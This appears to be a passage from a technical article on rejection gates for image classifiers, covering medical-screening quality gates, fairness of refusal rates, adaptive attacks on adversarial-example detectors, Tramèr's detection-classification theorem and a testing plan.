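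The gate removes images that are harder to classify. A separate model that predicts the affected gene had the right one among its top five guesses for 68.9% of accepted images and 33.8% of rejected ones. Naik and colleagues present this in their abstract as an improvement from 33.8% to 68.9%, but 33.8% is the score on rejected images, not the score without the gate. If about four in five images pass, the model would score about 62% without the gate, so the gate adds about 7 points while discarding many images for which the model's top five guesses included the right gene.

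Simple measurements agreed with the experts much less than the trained gate did. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.69 for the trained gate and 0.25 for the signal-to-noise ratio. BRISQUE, a quality score based on natural scene statistics, showed only slight agreement. An operator who used either measurement as a gate would refuse many images that a specialist could read.

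The affected groups also differ between settings. In *Image quality comparison of AirDoc portable retina camera versus eyer* (2024), patients with poor images were older than the rest (63.9 years on average, against 58.8), and sex made no significant difference. An operator therefore cannot rely on another hospital's study to predict which patients a gate will turn away.

### When refusals widen gaps in accuracy

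Refusals can also affect how accurate the remaining answers are for each group. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) studied classifiers that withhold their answer when their confidence is low. A volatility gate has a similar effect, because low-confidence inputs tend to change class when disturbed.

The experiments used five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text, each with a misleading clue that often accompanies the right answer. In one, the classifier has to detect fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays. Doctors commonly treat this with a chest tube, so a model may learn to detect the tube instead. It then does badly on patients who have fluid but no tube, and these patients may still be undiagnosed.

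As the classifiers refused more inputs, average accuracy rose on all five datasets, but accuracy for the worst-performing group rose less or fell. On MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, refusing half the inputs raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst. On CelebA, where the task is to identify hair colour in photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell.

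The explanation depends on the margin, Jones and colleagues' term for the classifier's confidence when it is right and minus its confidence when it is wrong. With a confidence threshold of τ, the system refuses every input with a margin between −τ and τ and keeps the confident answers, both right and wrong. In the invented example below, each group's margins follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and τ is 1.

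| Average margin in the group | Accuracy with no refusals | Accuracy on answered inputs | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 84% | 96% | 48% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 68% | 67% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 32% | 67% |

The first group gains 12 points and the second only 8, although more of the second group's answers are refused. The third group gets worse because most of its confident answers are wrong, so removing the doubtful ones leaves a higher proportion of mistakes. Jones and colleagues proved that accuracy without refusals determines whether refusing helps or hurts when margins follow a symmetric curve whose left half meets a certain condition, as a bell curve's does.

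The harm largely disappears if the classifier is about equally accurate for every group before it refuses anything. Jones and colleagues achieved this with group DRO, a training method that concentrates on whichever group has the highest loss. Refusing uncertain inputs then improved accuracy for every group. The method needs group labels for the training data, which a designer may not have. Groups with similar accuracy can still have different refusal rates, so the designer has to check those separately.

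These results apply less directly to a noise gate, which ignores the classifier's confidence. Suppose the classifier correctly classifies noisy images from one group but misclassifies those from another. A gate that rejects all of these images would deprive the first group of correct answers, while sparing the second group errors.

### Why one refusal rate is not enough

Suppose a gate has an overall false rejection rate of 1%. One group supplies 95% of legitimate inputs, and the gate rejects 0.5% of that group's legitimate inputs and 10.5% of everyone else's.

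| Group | Legitimate inputs | Refused | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 95,000 | 475 | 0.5% |
| Minority | 5,000 | 525 | 10.5% |
| All | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1.0% |

The gate meets its target exactly, but it refuses the minority 21 times as often as other inputs, and more than half of all refusals come from that 5% of inputs. Operators should report refusal rates by group and by condition, such as age, camera and lighting, along with the number of inputs behind each rate. A test set of 1,000 legitimate inputs would contain only about 50 from this minority. The gate would refuse about five of them, but chance could easily make it two or nine, so the measured rate could be anywhere from 4% to 18%.

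Some groups are hard to measure. Poschkamp and colleagues note that German researchers may not routinely collect data on ethnic background. The camera, the lighting and whether the patient had eye drops are easier to record, and they may reveal a cause of rejection that the operator can fix.

A separate threshold for each group would even out the refusal rates, but it would also admit noisier or more ambiguous images from the minority group. Admitting those images helps only if the model classifies them accurately.

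### Capturing the input again, or repairing it

Taking a new picture is often the easiest remedy, provided something changes between attempts. *Diagnostic test accuracy of diabetic retinopathy screening by physician graders* (2019) tested a handheld camera on 700 people with diabetes. Without eye drops, 31.0% had at least one eye that a grader could not judge. With drops, this fell to 11.4%. Using drops takes staff time, and the patient has to wait for them to work. Another photograph in the same bad light helps little, and retakes cannot fix a view blocked by a cataract, so the operator should limit the retries.

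Repairing a noisy image takes no more of the patient's time, but it can remove details the classifier needs. The first signs of diabetic retinopathy are tiny bulges in blood vessels, which appear as small dots and could be erased along with the noise.

A developer can instead adapt the classifier to poorer images. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* (2024) reports a 626-participant trial of a screening system that its developers had adjusted for a cheaper handheld camera with lower contrast. The system met all of the trial's accuracy targets, and the researchers found no racial, ethnic or sex bias. This approach requires a new round of development and testing, but it reduces the number of refusals.

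### Sending refusals to a person

In the Thai study, every patient with an ungradable image at first received an automatic referral. Beede and her colleagues changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed these images alongside the patient's medical records. The change spared some patients unnecessary travel, missed work and worry, but it took up the time of specialists who were already scarce.

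Thailand aimed to screen 60% of its 4.5 million people with diabetes each year, or 2.7 million. If one in five needed a review, the 200 specialists would have 540,000 reviews a year, or about 11 each per day, assuming 250 working days. That might be manageable if a review takes two minutes, but not if each patient needs a full examination.

Queues also grow quickly once refusals exceed the reviewers' capacity. Suppose a system receives 40,000 images a day and reviewers can check 500. If the gate refuses 1%, they can check all 400 refused images. If a new camera raises the refusal rate to 1.5%, the gate refuses 600 images a day and the backlog grows by 100 a day. After 30 days it reaches 3,000 images, or six days' work.

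An attacker could cause the same backlog by submitting 200 noisy pictures a day, without having to fool the classifier. Limits on refusals per account and a separate queue for urgent cases would reduce the damage. Reviewers who see mostly false alarms may also start approving images without looking closely.

### Using a safe default

The system can also return whichever answer does the least harm if it is wrong. Healio's *AI system rivals human screeners for identifying diabetic retinopathy* (2019) reports that EyeArt gives a positive result for retinopathy when it cannot screen an image. The patient then sees a specialist, so a serious case is not missed because of a poor photograph, but some patients go to appointments they don't need.

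Poschkamp and colleagues estimated this cost for their 1,716 patients, assuming that everyone without a result would see an ophthalmologist.

| System | Patients referred | Severe cases missed |
|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | 900 | 2 |
| RetCAD, standard threshold | 369 | 13 |
| RetCAD, lower threshold for referral | 766 | 2 |

Of the 900 referrals with IDx-DR, 571 were patients for whom it gave no result. RetCAD scored poor images instead of refusing them. With a lower referral threshold, it missed the same number of severe cases as IDx-DR and made 134 fewer referrals. The comparison somewhat favours RetCAD because Poschkamp and colleagues chose the lower threshold using the same patients. Still, it suggests that answering cautiously on poor images, instead of refusing them, can reduce referrals without missing more severe cases.

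A gate can also have a middle category. *Clinical validation of artificial intelligence algorithms* (2026) sorted eye images into three levels of quality. The researchers did not evaluate images at the lowest level, and they graded those at the middle level with extra care.

Sending rejected inputs to a fallback by default is safe only while the fallback has spare capacity. If unnecessary referrals fill a clinic's appointments, patients with real disease wait longer.

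### Telling an attack from a new class

The right response to a refused input depends on why it looks unusual. An attack may justify blocking an account, while a picture of something the classifier never learned calls for new training data. Lopez Pellcier, Giatgong and colleagues, in *UNICAD*, propose a way to tell the two apart. Their system extends Sim-DNN, the detector that compares an image's features with stored prototypes of each class:

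1. As in Sim-DNN, an image is suspicious if its similarity to the nearest prototype is unusually low. Otherwise the system returns that prototype's class.
2. A denoising network cleans the suspicious image, and the system measures the similarity again.
3. If the similarity has recovered, the system labels the original as attacked and returns the class of the cleaned copy. If it is still low, the system decides that the image belongs to a new class and stores a new prototype for it.

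This works only if the denoiser removes attacks but leaves unfamiliar objects unchanged. Lopez Pellcier and colleagues trained it on clean images and FGSM versions of them, with the clean image as the target for both. The loss combines squared error, SSIM and the difference between the two images' features.

The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 with features from DINOv2, a large pretrained image network. The first four rows give the percentage of images classified correctly, and the last gives the score for detecting the new class.

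| Test images | No defence | Denoiser on every image | Full UNICAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 97.6% | 97.2% | 92.9% |
| PGD, strength 0.01 | 56.8% | 90.6% | 77.8% |
| PGD, strength 0.3 | 0.7% | 92.7% | 82.3% |
| CW | 0.8% | 93.7% | 79.3% |
| Trucks, as a new class | 0% | – | 83.4% |

UNICAD does far better under attack than the undefended network, but worse than denoising every image. Recognising new classes requires a prototype-based classifier, and together they lower accuracy by 4 to 14 points. An operator who expects attacks but no new classes would do better with the denoiser alone. UNICAD's accuracy also depends on the choice of features. With the older VGG16 network, it scored 80.9% on clean images and 62.3% on trucks.

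For the truck test, Lopez Pellcier and colleagues trained the system on the other nine classes. Trucks are a hard case because they resemble cars, which the system had learned. But all the test images were trucks, so the score does not measure how often the system mistakes a familiar object for a new class.

The paper also does not report how many attacked images UNICAD labels as a new class, which is the mistake the system was meant to prevent. UNICAD classified 77.8% of the weaker PGD images correctly, so it can have labelled at most 22.2% of them as new.

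The design also has no category for genuine images of familiar objects that look unusual. If the denoiser cleans up a grainy photograph of a cat, the similarity recovers and the system reports an attack. A cat with a rare coat may still look unfamiliar after denoising, so the system would assign it a new class. An attack that the denoiser fails to remove would also become a prototype, and later copies of it could then pass as normal. The tests include no accidentally damaged images, so how often such mistakes occur is unknown. Until someone measures this, a person should check the image before the system stores a new prototype or the operator blocks an account.

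## Testing a gate against an attacker who knows it

Most of the detection rates reported so far were measured on attacks designed to fool only the classifier. A gate that catches nearly all of these attacks may catch few from an adaptive attacker, who designs inputs to fool both the classifier and the gate.

### Why a list of known attacks says little

An attack such as PGD follows the gradient of the classifier's loss without accounting for the gate's score, so its images get suspicious scores only as a side effect. Even if a gate catches 95% of them, an attacker who can compute the score can search for images that fool the classifier and keep the score low.

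If an attacker may change each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by up to 8 grey levels, each value has up to 17 possible settings, which allows up to 17³⁰⁷² images, a number with 3,780 digits. A test with ten attacks tries ten of these images for each photograph, while the attacker needs only one that the gate accepts and the classifier gets wrong.

An attacker who knows a noise gate's threshold also knows how much noise they can add. If the threshold is 6 grey levels and a photograph already has 3 levels of noise, the attacker can add √(36 − 9), or about 5.2 levels. Goodfellow and colleagues needed only about one level to fool GoogLeNet. An attacker can evade a volatility gate by pushing the image further into the wrong class, as FGSM may do by accident.

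Even a strong standard test can miss a weakness specific to one defence. RobustBench, a public ranking of adversarially trained classifiers, lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks, beside the lowest accuracy anyone has measured. Bunzel lists a model with 75.28% as the best on CIFAR-10, but its accuracy falls to 73.10% under an attack adapted to its design, which puts another model first with 73.71%. A third model falls from 71.28% to 64.20% when testers add images made to fool the older network it was built from. None of these classifiers has a gate. Adding one gives an attacker another part to study, and gates have no equally established standard test.

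### Re-tests of published gates

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, reports that many published detectors failed completely when re-tested. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detection methods in a 2017 paper. Tramèr also lists denoising, compression and randomness among the simple defences known to be ineffective, and many noise and volatility gates depend on such operations.

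*Adversarial Example Defenses: Ensembles of Weak Defenses Are Not Strong* (He et al., 2017) found that an attacker who allowed for every part of a combined defence could still defeat it with small changes to the input. One of the defences tested was feature squeezing, which combines several filters. The 99.2% detection rate calculated for three independent checks does not apply here, because it assumes that each check misses attacks by chance, whereas an adaptive attacker searches for an image that all three miss.

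Feature squeezing has also performed poorly against attacks that weren't designed to evade it. In *Provable Adversarial Detection*, Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026) measured how often it correctly told clean CIFAR-10 images from attacked ones. Its accuracy was 82.7% for AutoAttack, 60.9% for FGSM and 50.0% for an attack on the image's frequencies, which is no better than guessing if half the images are clean. They were comparing feature squeezing with their own detector, so they may have tuned it less carefully than theirs.

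Some recent papers include adaptive attacks. Kaul and colleagues' detector compares an image with known images by the network's internal features and by a coarsened version of the pixels. The coarsening rounds each value up or down to a neighbouring prime, depending on a secret bit, so 0.38 becomes 0.37 or 0.41. Under AutoAttack, the detector was right 97.9% of the time on CIFAR-10. Against attackers who knew the method but not the secret bits, it was right between 84% and 90% of the time on three datasets, an error rate roughly five to eight times as high. The tests do not show what would happen if the bits leaked. The paper's proofs also depend on assumptions about how the network behaves close to each image.

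*Learning to Verify* (2026) sets its detector to refuse 5% of clean inputs, then attacks that detector and each rival, using the target's own score to guide the attack. This is fairer than testing every method on the same images, because each one faces an attacker who knows it. The training step that gives the paper its name made the system more accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images, but the system separated adaptive attacks from clean images better without it. Choosing between the two versions by clean accuracy alone would therefore favor the one that is weaker against an attacker who knows the gate.

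### Robust accuracy with rejection

A detection rate describes the gate alone. Robust accuracy with rejection describes the gate and the classifier together, and it counts the worst change an attacker could make instead of an average over known attacks. For a distance ε, it is the share of inputs x with true label y that meet both conditions:

f(x) = y

f(x̂) = y or "refuse", for every x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε

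Here f is the classifier with its gate, and d is the distance between two images. The usual choices for d are L∞, the largest change to any pixel value, and L2, the Euclidean length of the change.

| Clean image | Altered versions within ε | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, correct label | All get the correct label | Success |
| Accepted, correct label | Some get the correct label, the gate refuses the rest | Success |
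| Accepted, correct label | One gets a wrong label, the gate refuses the rest | Failure |
| Refused | The gate refuses all | Failure |

Because refusing a clean image counts as a failure, a gate cannot score well by refusing everything. But the measure would not penalize a gate that accepted each test photograph and refused any copy with a single changed pixel, although such a gate would be useless with a real camera. The designer therefore has to test separately whether the gate accepts images with harmless changes.

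For a classifier that never refuses, the measure is the same as ordinary robust accuracy, so gated systems can be compared with the models on RobustBench, which have been tested far more thoroughly.

### A robust gate implies a robust classifier

Tramèr considers two hypothetical claims about CIFAR-10 and proves that they are equivalent if computing time does not matter. The first is that a classifier is right on 90% of images under any change of up to 4 grey levels. The second is that a classifier with a gate has a robust accuracy with rejection of 90% for changes of up to 8 levels. Experts would have doubted the first claim in 2022, when the best classifier trained without extra data reached about 79% at 4 levels. The second is harder to judge without the proof, because refusing an altered image seems easier than classifying it.

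The theorem states that if a gated classifier has a given robust accuracy with rejection at distance ε, it can be turned into a classifier that never refuses and is at least as robust at distance ε/2. The new classifier works as follows on an input x̂:

1. Run the gated classifier on x̂. If it accepts x̂, return its answer.
2. If it refuses, search the images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it accepts, and return its answer for that image.
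3. If there is no such image, guess.

To prove the theorem, suppose the new classifier gets x̂ wrong, where x̂ is an altered version of x at most ε/2 away. There are three ways this can happen:

- **The answer came from step 1.** The gated classifier accepted x̂ with a wrong label, and x̂ is within ε of x.
- **The answer came from step 2.** The gated classifier accepted some image x′ with a wrong label. By the triangle inequality, which says that a detour is never shorter than the direct route, d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.
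- **The answer was a guess.** The gated classifier refused every image within ε/2 of x̂. The clean image x is one of those, so the gate refused it too.

In each case, the gated classifier had already failed on x under the definition above. The new classifier can therefore fail only on images where the old one failed. For example, with ε at 8 grey levels, the attacker moves each value by at most 4 and the search moves it by at most another 4, so the total change stays within the 8 levels the gate was meant to handle.

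Error-correcting codes work in a similar way. A code that can detect up to a given number of errors in a message can correct up to half as many by choosing the nearest valid message.

### Does a slow classifier matter?

Nobody could run step 2 by brute force, because up to 9³⁰⁷² images lie within 4 grey levels of a CIFAR-10 image. No known shortcut is guaranteed to find an accepted one. It may therefore seem unimportant that such a classifier would exist. Most researchers already assume that robust classification is possible, because people can do it.

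Tramèr answers that the theorem shows how to build a robust classifier from a trained detector, with no additional training data. The evidence suggests that lack of data limits robust classifiers more than lack of computing power. Adversarial training can already make a network robust on all of its CIFAR-10 training images, but robustness on new images remains difficult. Nobody has found a way to gain much more robustness from extra computation, though Tramèr acknowledges that nobody has ruled it out. The theorem therefore gives good reason to recheck a detector's results, since they would amount to a breakthrough in classification if correct, but it cannot prove them wrong.

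### The converse

Conversely, a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2 can be turned into a gated classifier robust at ε. The gate searches all images within ε/2 of the input and rejects the input if the classifier labels any of them differently from the input.

Suppose this gate accepts x̂ with a wrong label, and x̂ is within ε of x. The image halfway between them is within ε/2 of both. The original classifier must give this image the same wrong label as x̂, since the gate would otherwise have refused x̂. The classifier therefore mislabels an image within ε/2 of x, so it is not robust on x at that distance.

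This is the robustness-radius gate that Liu and colleagues built, with the threshold at ε/2. It can reject many clean images that the model classifies correctly. The leading RobustBench model is right on 93.68% of clean CIFAR-10 images and on 73.71% under changes of up to 8 grey levels. With this gate, it would be robust with rejection at 16 levels on 73.71% of images, but the gate would reject 20% of all clean images even though the model classifies them correctly.

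Results with mathematical guarantees fit the theorem well. Tramèr compares a classifier certified on 39% of CIFAR-10 images at a distance of 4 grey levels with a separately developed detector certified on 37% at 8 levels. At 8 and 16 levels, the figures are 33% and 32%. The option to refuse inputs roughly doubled the distance these methods could handle, as the theorem predicts, but brought little other benefit.

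### Checking a published result

Tramèr applied the theorem to 14 published detectors. The results for 12 of them implied classifiers more robust than the best then known, usually by a wide margin. One CIFAR-10 detector had a claimed robust accuracy with rejection of at least 75% at an L2 distance of 2.9, or about 13 grey levels per value if the change is spread evenly. The best classifier reached 30% robust accuracy at half that distance.

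Most of the 14 detectors had been tested only on fixed attacks. Feature squeezing was among the 12 whose reported robustness exceeded that of the best classifier at half the distance, although its margin was smaller. Its reported robust accuracy on ImageNet was at least 67% at an L2 distance of 1.0, compared with 54% for the best classifier at 0.5.

Anyone can make the same check with a published paper and a calculator. First, estimate the robust accuracy that the paper's results imply:

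robust accuracy with rejection ≥ 100% − false rejection rate − false acceptance rate − classifier's error on clean inputs

A reader can then compare the estimate with the best robust classifier's result at half the attack distance. If the estimate is much higher, the attacks in the paper were probably too weak.

The subtraction gives a minimum because it can count the same image twice, for example when the classifier gets it wrong and the gate also refuses it. Both error rates must come from the same threshold, so an AUC alone is not enough. The estimate also assumes that the paper's attacks are the worst possible, which is what is being tested.

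Raghuram and colleagues (2021) tested their detector with adaptive attacks, but it still failed the check. On CIFAR-10, it rejected 20% of clean images and missed 19% of attacks at an L2 distance of 4, and the classifier's error was 5%. These figures imply a robust accuracy of 100 − 20 − 19 − 5 = 56% at a distance of 2, where the best classifier reached 10%. On MNIST, they allowed changes larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker with that much freedom could often replace the digit with a different one, so a good result mainly shows that the attack was weak.

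Forgetting to halve the distance can distort the comparison between a gate and a classifier. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), one small adversarially trained network scored 46.95% on CIFAR-10 at 8 grey levels and 22.29% at 16. A gate that scored 40% at 16 levels would look impressive next to the 22.29%, but under the theorem the right comparison is the 46.95% at 8 levels, which makes the gate unremarkable.

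### The check applied to a detector from 2025

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Models Are Vulnerable, But Adversarial Examples Are Even More Vulnerable*, describe a volatility gate that covers part of the image. It slides a dark square across the picture, classifies the image at each of n positions, and averages the entropy of the outputs:

H = (1/n) · Σ over positions i of ( −Σ over classes c of p_ic · log₂ p_ic )

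Entropy is zero when the classifier is certain and reaches 3.3 bits when all ten CIFAR-10 classes are equally likely. The gate refuses the image if the entropy is above a threshold, which is 0.1 by default. This is strict, since a classifier that assigns 99% to one class and 1% to another already has an entropy of 0.08.

With a 7-by-7-pixel square, the gate caught 75% of PGD images, and 76.53% of the images it flagged were attacks. These percentages fit a test with 100 attacked and 100 clean images. If 75 correct alarms were 76.53% of the total, the gate flagged 98 images, of which 23 were clean. Li and colleagues give the classifier's accuracy as 96%, so the estimate is:

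100 − 23 − 25 − 4 = 48%

The table shows the same calculation for four attacks that limit the change to each pixel value. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

| Attack | Clean images refused | Attacks missed | Implied robust accuracy with rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 22% | 7% | 67% |
| PGD | 23% | 25% | 48% |
| APGD | 32% | 18% | 46% |
| BIM | 56% | 19% | 21% |

For an attack of 8 grey levels, the right comparison is the best classifier under an attack of 4 levels. RobustBench ranks CIFAR-10 models at 8 levels, where the leader scores 73.71%. At 4 levels, that model must score between 73.71% and its clean accuracy of 93.68%. The same range applies for any attack of up to 16 levels, because half that distance is at most 8.

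The detector passes because all four results are below 73.71%. They do not imply a breakthrough, so they are not suspiciously good. But passing is not evidence that the gate would stop an adaptive attacker, because all the attacks were fixed and Li and colleagues chose the best threshold for each one separately. A gate in use has only one threshold, and an attacker can choose whichever attack works best against it.

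The calculation also changes how the gate compares with adversarial training. Li and colleagues compare their 76% for PGD with about 47% for adversarially trained versions of the same network. However, the 76% measures how often the gate decides correctly on a mixture of clean and attacked images, while the 47% appears to measure how often the classifier labels attacked images correctly. On robust accuracy with rejection, the gate scores 48%, against 47% for adversarial training. With only 100 images of each kind, chance could move the 48% by about 12 points in either direction, so these tests show no advantage for the gate.

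### What the theorem does not cover

The theorem concerns the worst change within a given distance, which accidents rarely produce. Suppose a gated classifier fails on one in a million altered versions of each image. Its robust accuracy with rejection is zero because an attacker could find that version, but sensor noise would almost never produce it. A gate meant for corrupted inputs, or for attackers who never learn it exists, can therefore be useful even if its detection rates fail the check.

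The theorem also doesn't cover patch attacks, which change a small area of the image as much as the attacker likes, for example with a printed sticker. The usual measure of a patch's size, the number of neighbouring pixels that change, does not obey the triangle inequality. If an attacker puts one sticker in the top left corner and then another in the bottom right, each step is a small patch, but no single small patch turns the original image into the final one. The second case of the proof therefore fails, and claims about patch detectors need to be tested separately.

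### Attacks on the score itself

Some gates reject images with poor quality scores. Scores that need no reference image are convenient, but most of the newer ones are computed by neural networks, which are themselves vulnerable to adversarial examples.

*Comparing the Robustness of Modern No-Reference Image- and Video-Quality Metrics* (Antsiferova, Abud and colleagues, 2023) tested 15 quality scores with nine attacks. The attacks resemble those on classifiers, but they raise the quality score without improving the picture. Only some of the scores resisted well. Three of the attacks each add a single pattern that raises the score of any image, so an attacker has to compute it only once. People already have a reason to inflate quality scores, because search engines use quality to rank pictures. Some video encoders also have settings that raise a quality score, sometimes making the video look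 worse.

Antsiferova and colleagues used MSE, PSNR and SSIM to measure the damage because these compare an image with its original and involve no trained network. PSNR is hard to manipulate in this setting because any changed pixel lowers it. They also cite a 2023 study by Ghildyal and Liu, which found that changes too small to see could alter six reference-based scores, and that the more accurate learned scores were less robust than traditional ones.

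SSIM loses much of this stability in a gate that makes its reference from the input, because an attacker who changes the input also changes the reference. A change smooth enough to survive the denoising or rescaling step appears in both images and barely lowers their similarity. A stored reference, such as a photograph of a correctly made machine part, avoids this problem because it does not change with the input.

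### Certified smoothing

Smoothing can limit how far an attacker moves a score. The gate makes many copies of the input, adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each, and uses the median of their scores. If an attacker changes the input by an L2 distance of at most δ, the new median must lie between two percentiles of the scores that the original input would have had:

Φ(−δ/σ) and Φ(δ/σ)

Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve below z standard deviations. The limits are the 31st and 69th percentiles for δ = σ/2, and the 16th and 84th for δ = σ. They hold for any score and any attack within distance δ, apart from a small sampling error, because the gate uses a finite number of copies.

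However, the limits are useful only for small changes. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and σ = 0.25, a change of length σ spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image alters each value by about 1.2 grey levels. An FGSM change of 8 levels per value has a length of 1.74, about seven times σ. At that length the two percentiles are practically 0 and 100, so the limits exclude almost nothing.

Smoothing also works poorly with some scores. Noise with σ = 0.25 is about 64 grey levels, so an 8-level attack would raise the total noise level by less than 1%, which a noise gate could hardly detect.

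Guaranteeing the whole gate requires refusing many clean inputs. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) decides which inputs are safely far from a boundary by using a limit on how fast the classifier's output can change. On MNIST, its detectors caught every attack. They refused fewer than 3% of clean digits at distances up to 0.2, but about 17% at 1.0 and 80% at 3.0. On ImageNet, they caught at least 98.8% of attacks at every distance tested, and false rejections rose to nearly 55% at 1.0. A rival method based on randomised smoothing refused more than half of clean ImageNet photographs from a distance of 0.4 and all of them from 0.6.

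If these are L2 distances, as is usual for smoothing, a distance of 1.0 averages less than one grey level per value on a 224-by-224 colour photograph. Few operators could accept such a refusal rate to protect against such a small change. A certified gate is more practical for simple images such as digits, or where refusals do little harm.

### A test plan

The designer should fix the threshold, the code and all settings before testing the gate on fresh inputs. The tests below go from least to most demanding, so a gate that fails an early test doesn't need the later ones.

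1. **Clean data.** Measure the false rejection rate and the classifier's accuracy on accepted and refused inputs separately. For a target of 1%, 10,000 inputs give a measured rate that chance moves by about 0.2 points either way.
2. **Graded corruptions.** Apply noise, blur, compression and changes in brightness, each at several strengths from barely visible to ruinous. At each strength, record how many correct answers the gate discards and how many wrong ones it stops. Blur deserves particular attention, since it was the hardest of 13 alterations for Kaul and colleagues' detector, which was right only 85.7% of the time.
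3. **Known attacks.** Include single-step and many-step attacks, attacks that change few pixels, and smooth or geometric changes, and leave some of them out of any training. Count only attacks that fool the classifier, and report detection at a fixed false rejection rate. *NeuroTrace* (2026) gives the share caught when the detector refuses 1% of clean inputs, and the share of clean inputs refused when it catches 95% of attacks. Both are more useful to an operator than an AUC.
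4. **Adaptive attacks.** Give the gate's full design and threshold to testers who did not build it and would like to break it. If the design relies on a secret, test it both with the secret hidden and with the secret revealed. Report robust accuracy with rejection at several distances, and make the half-distance check.
5. **Refusals by group.** Break down the results for both clean and corrupted inputs by class, group and recording conditions.

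The adaptive test also needs checking, because a faulty attack makes any gate look strong. Robust accuracy should fall as the attacker is allowed to change the input more. For the small CIFAR-10 network above, it fell from 46.95% at 8 grey levels to 11.48% at 32. If accuracy hardly changes, the testers should first suspect a fault in the attack.

The number of attacks also affects how precisely a test measures the detection rate. *Learning to Verify* keeps 1,000 successful attacks for each evaluation, which gives a detection rate of 80% a margin of error of about 2.5 points, compared with 8 points for 100 attacks. Testing more images does not make a weak attack stronger, so testers with limited time should improve the attack first.
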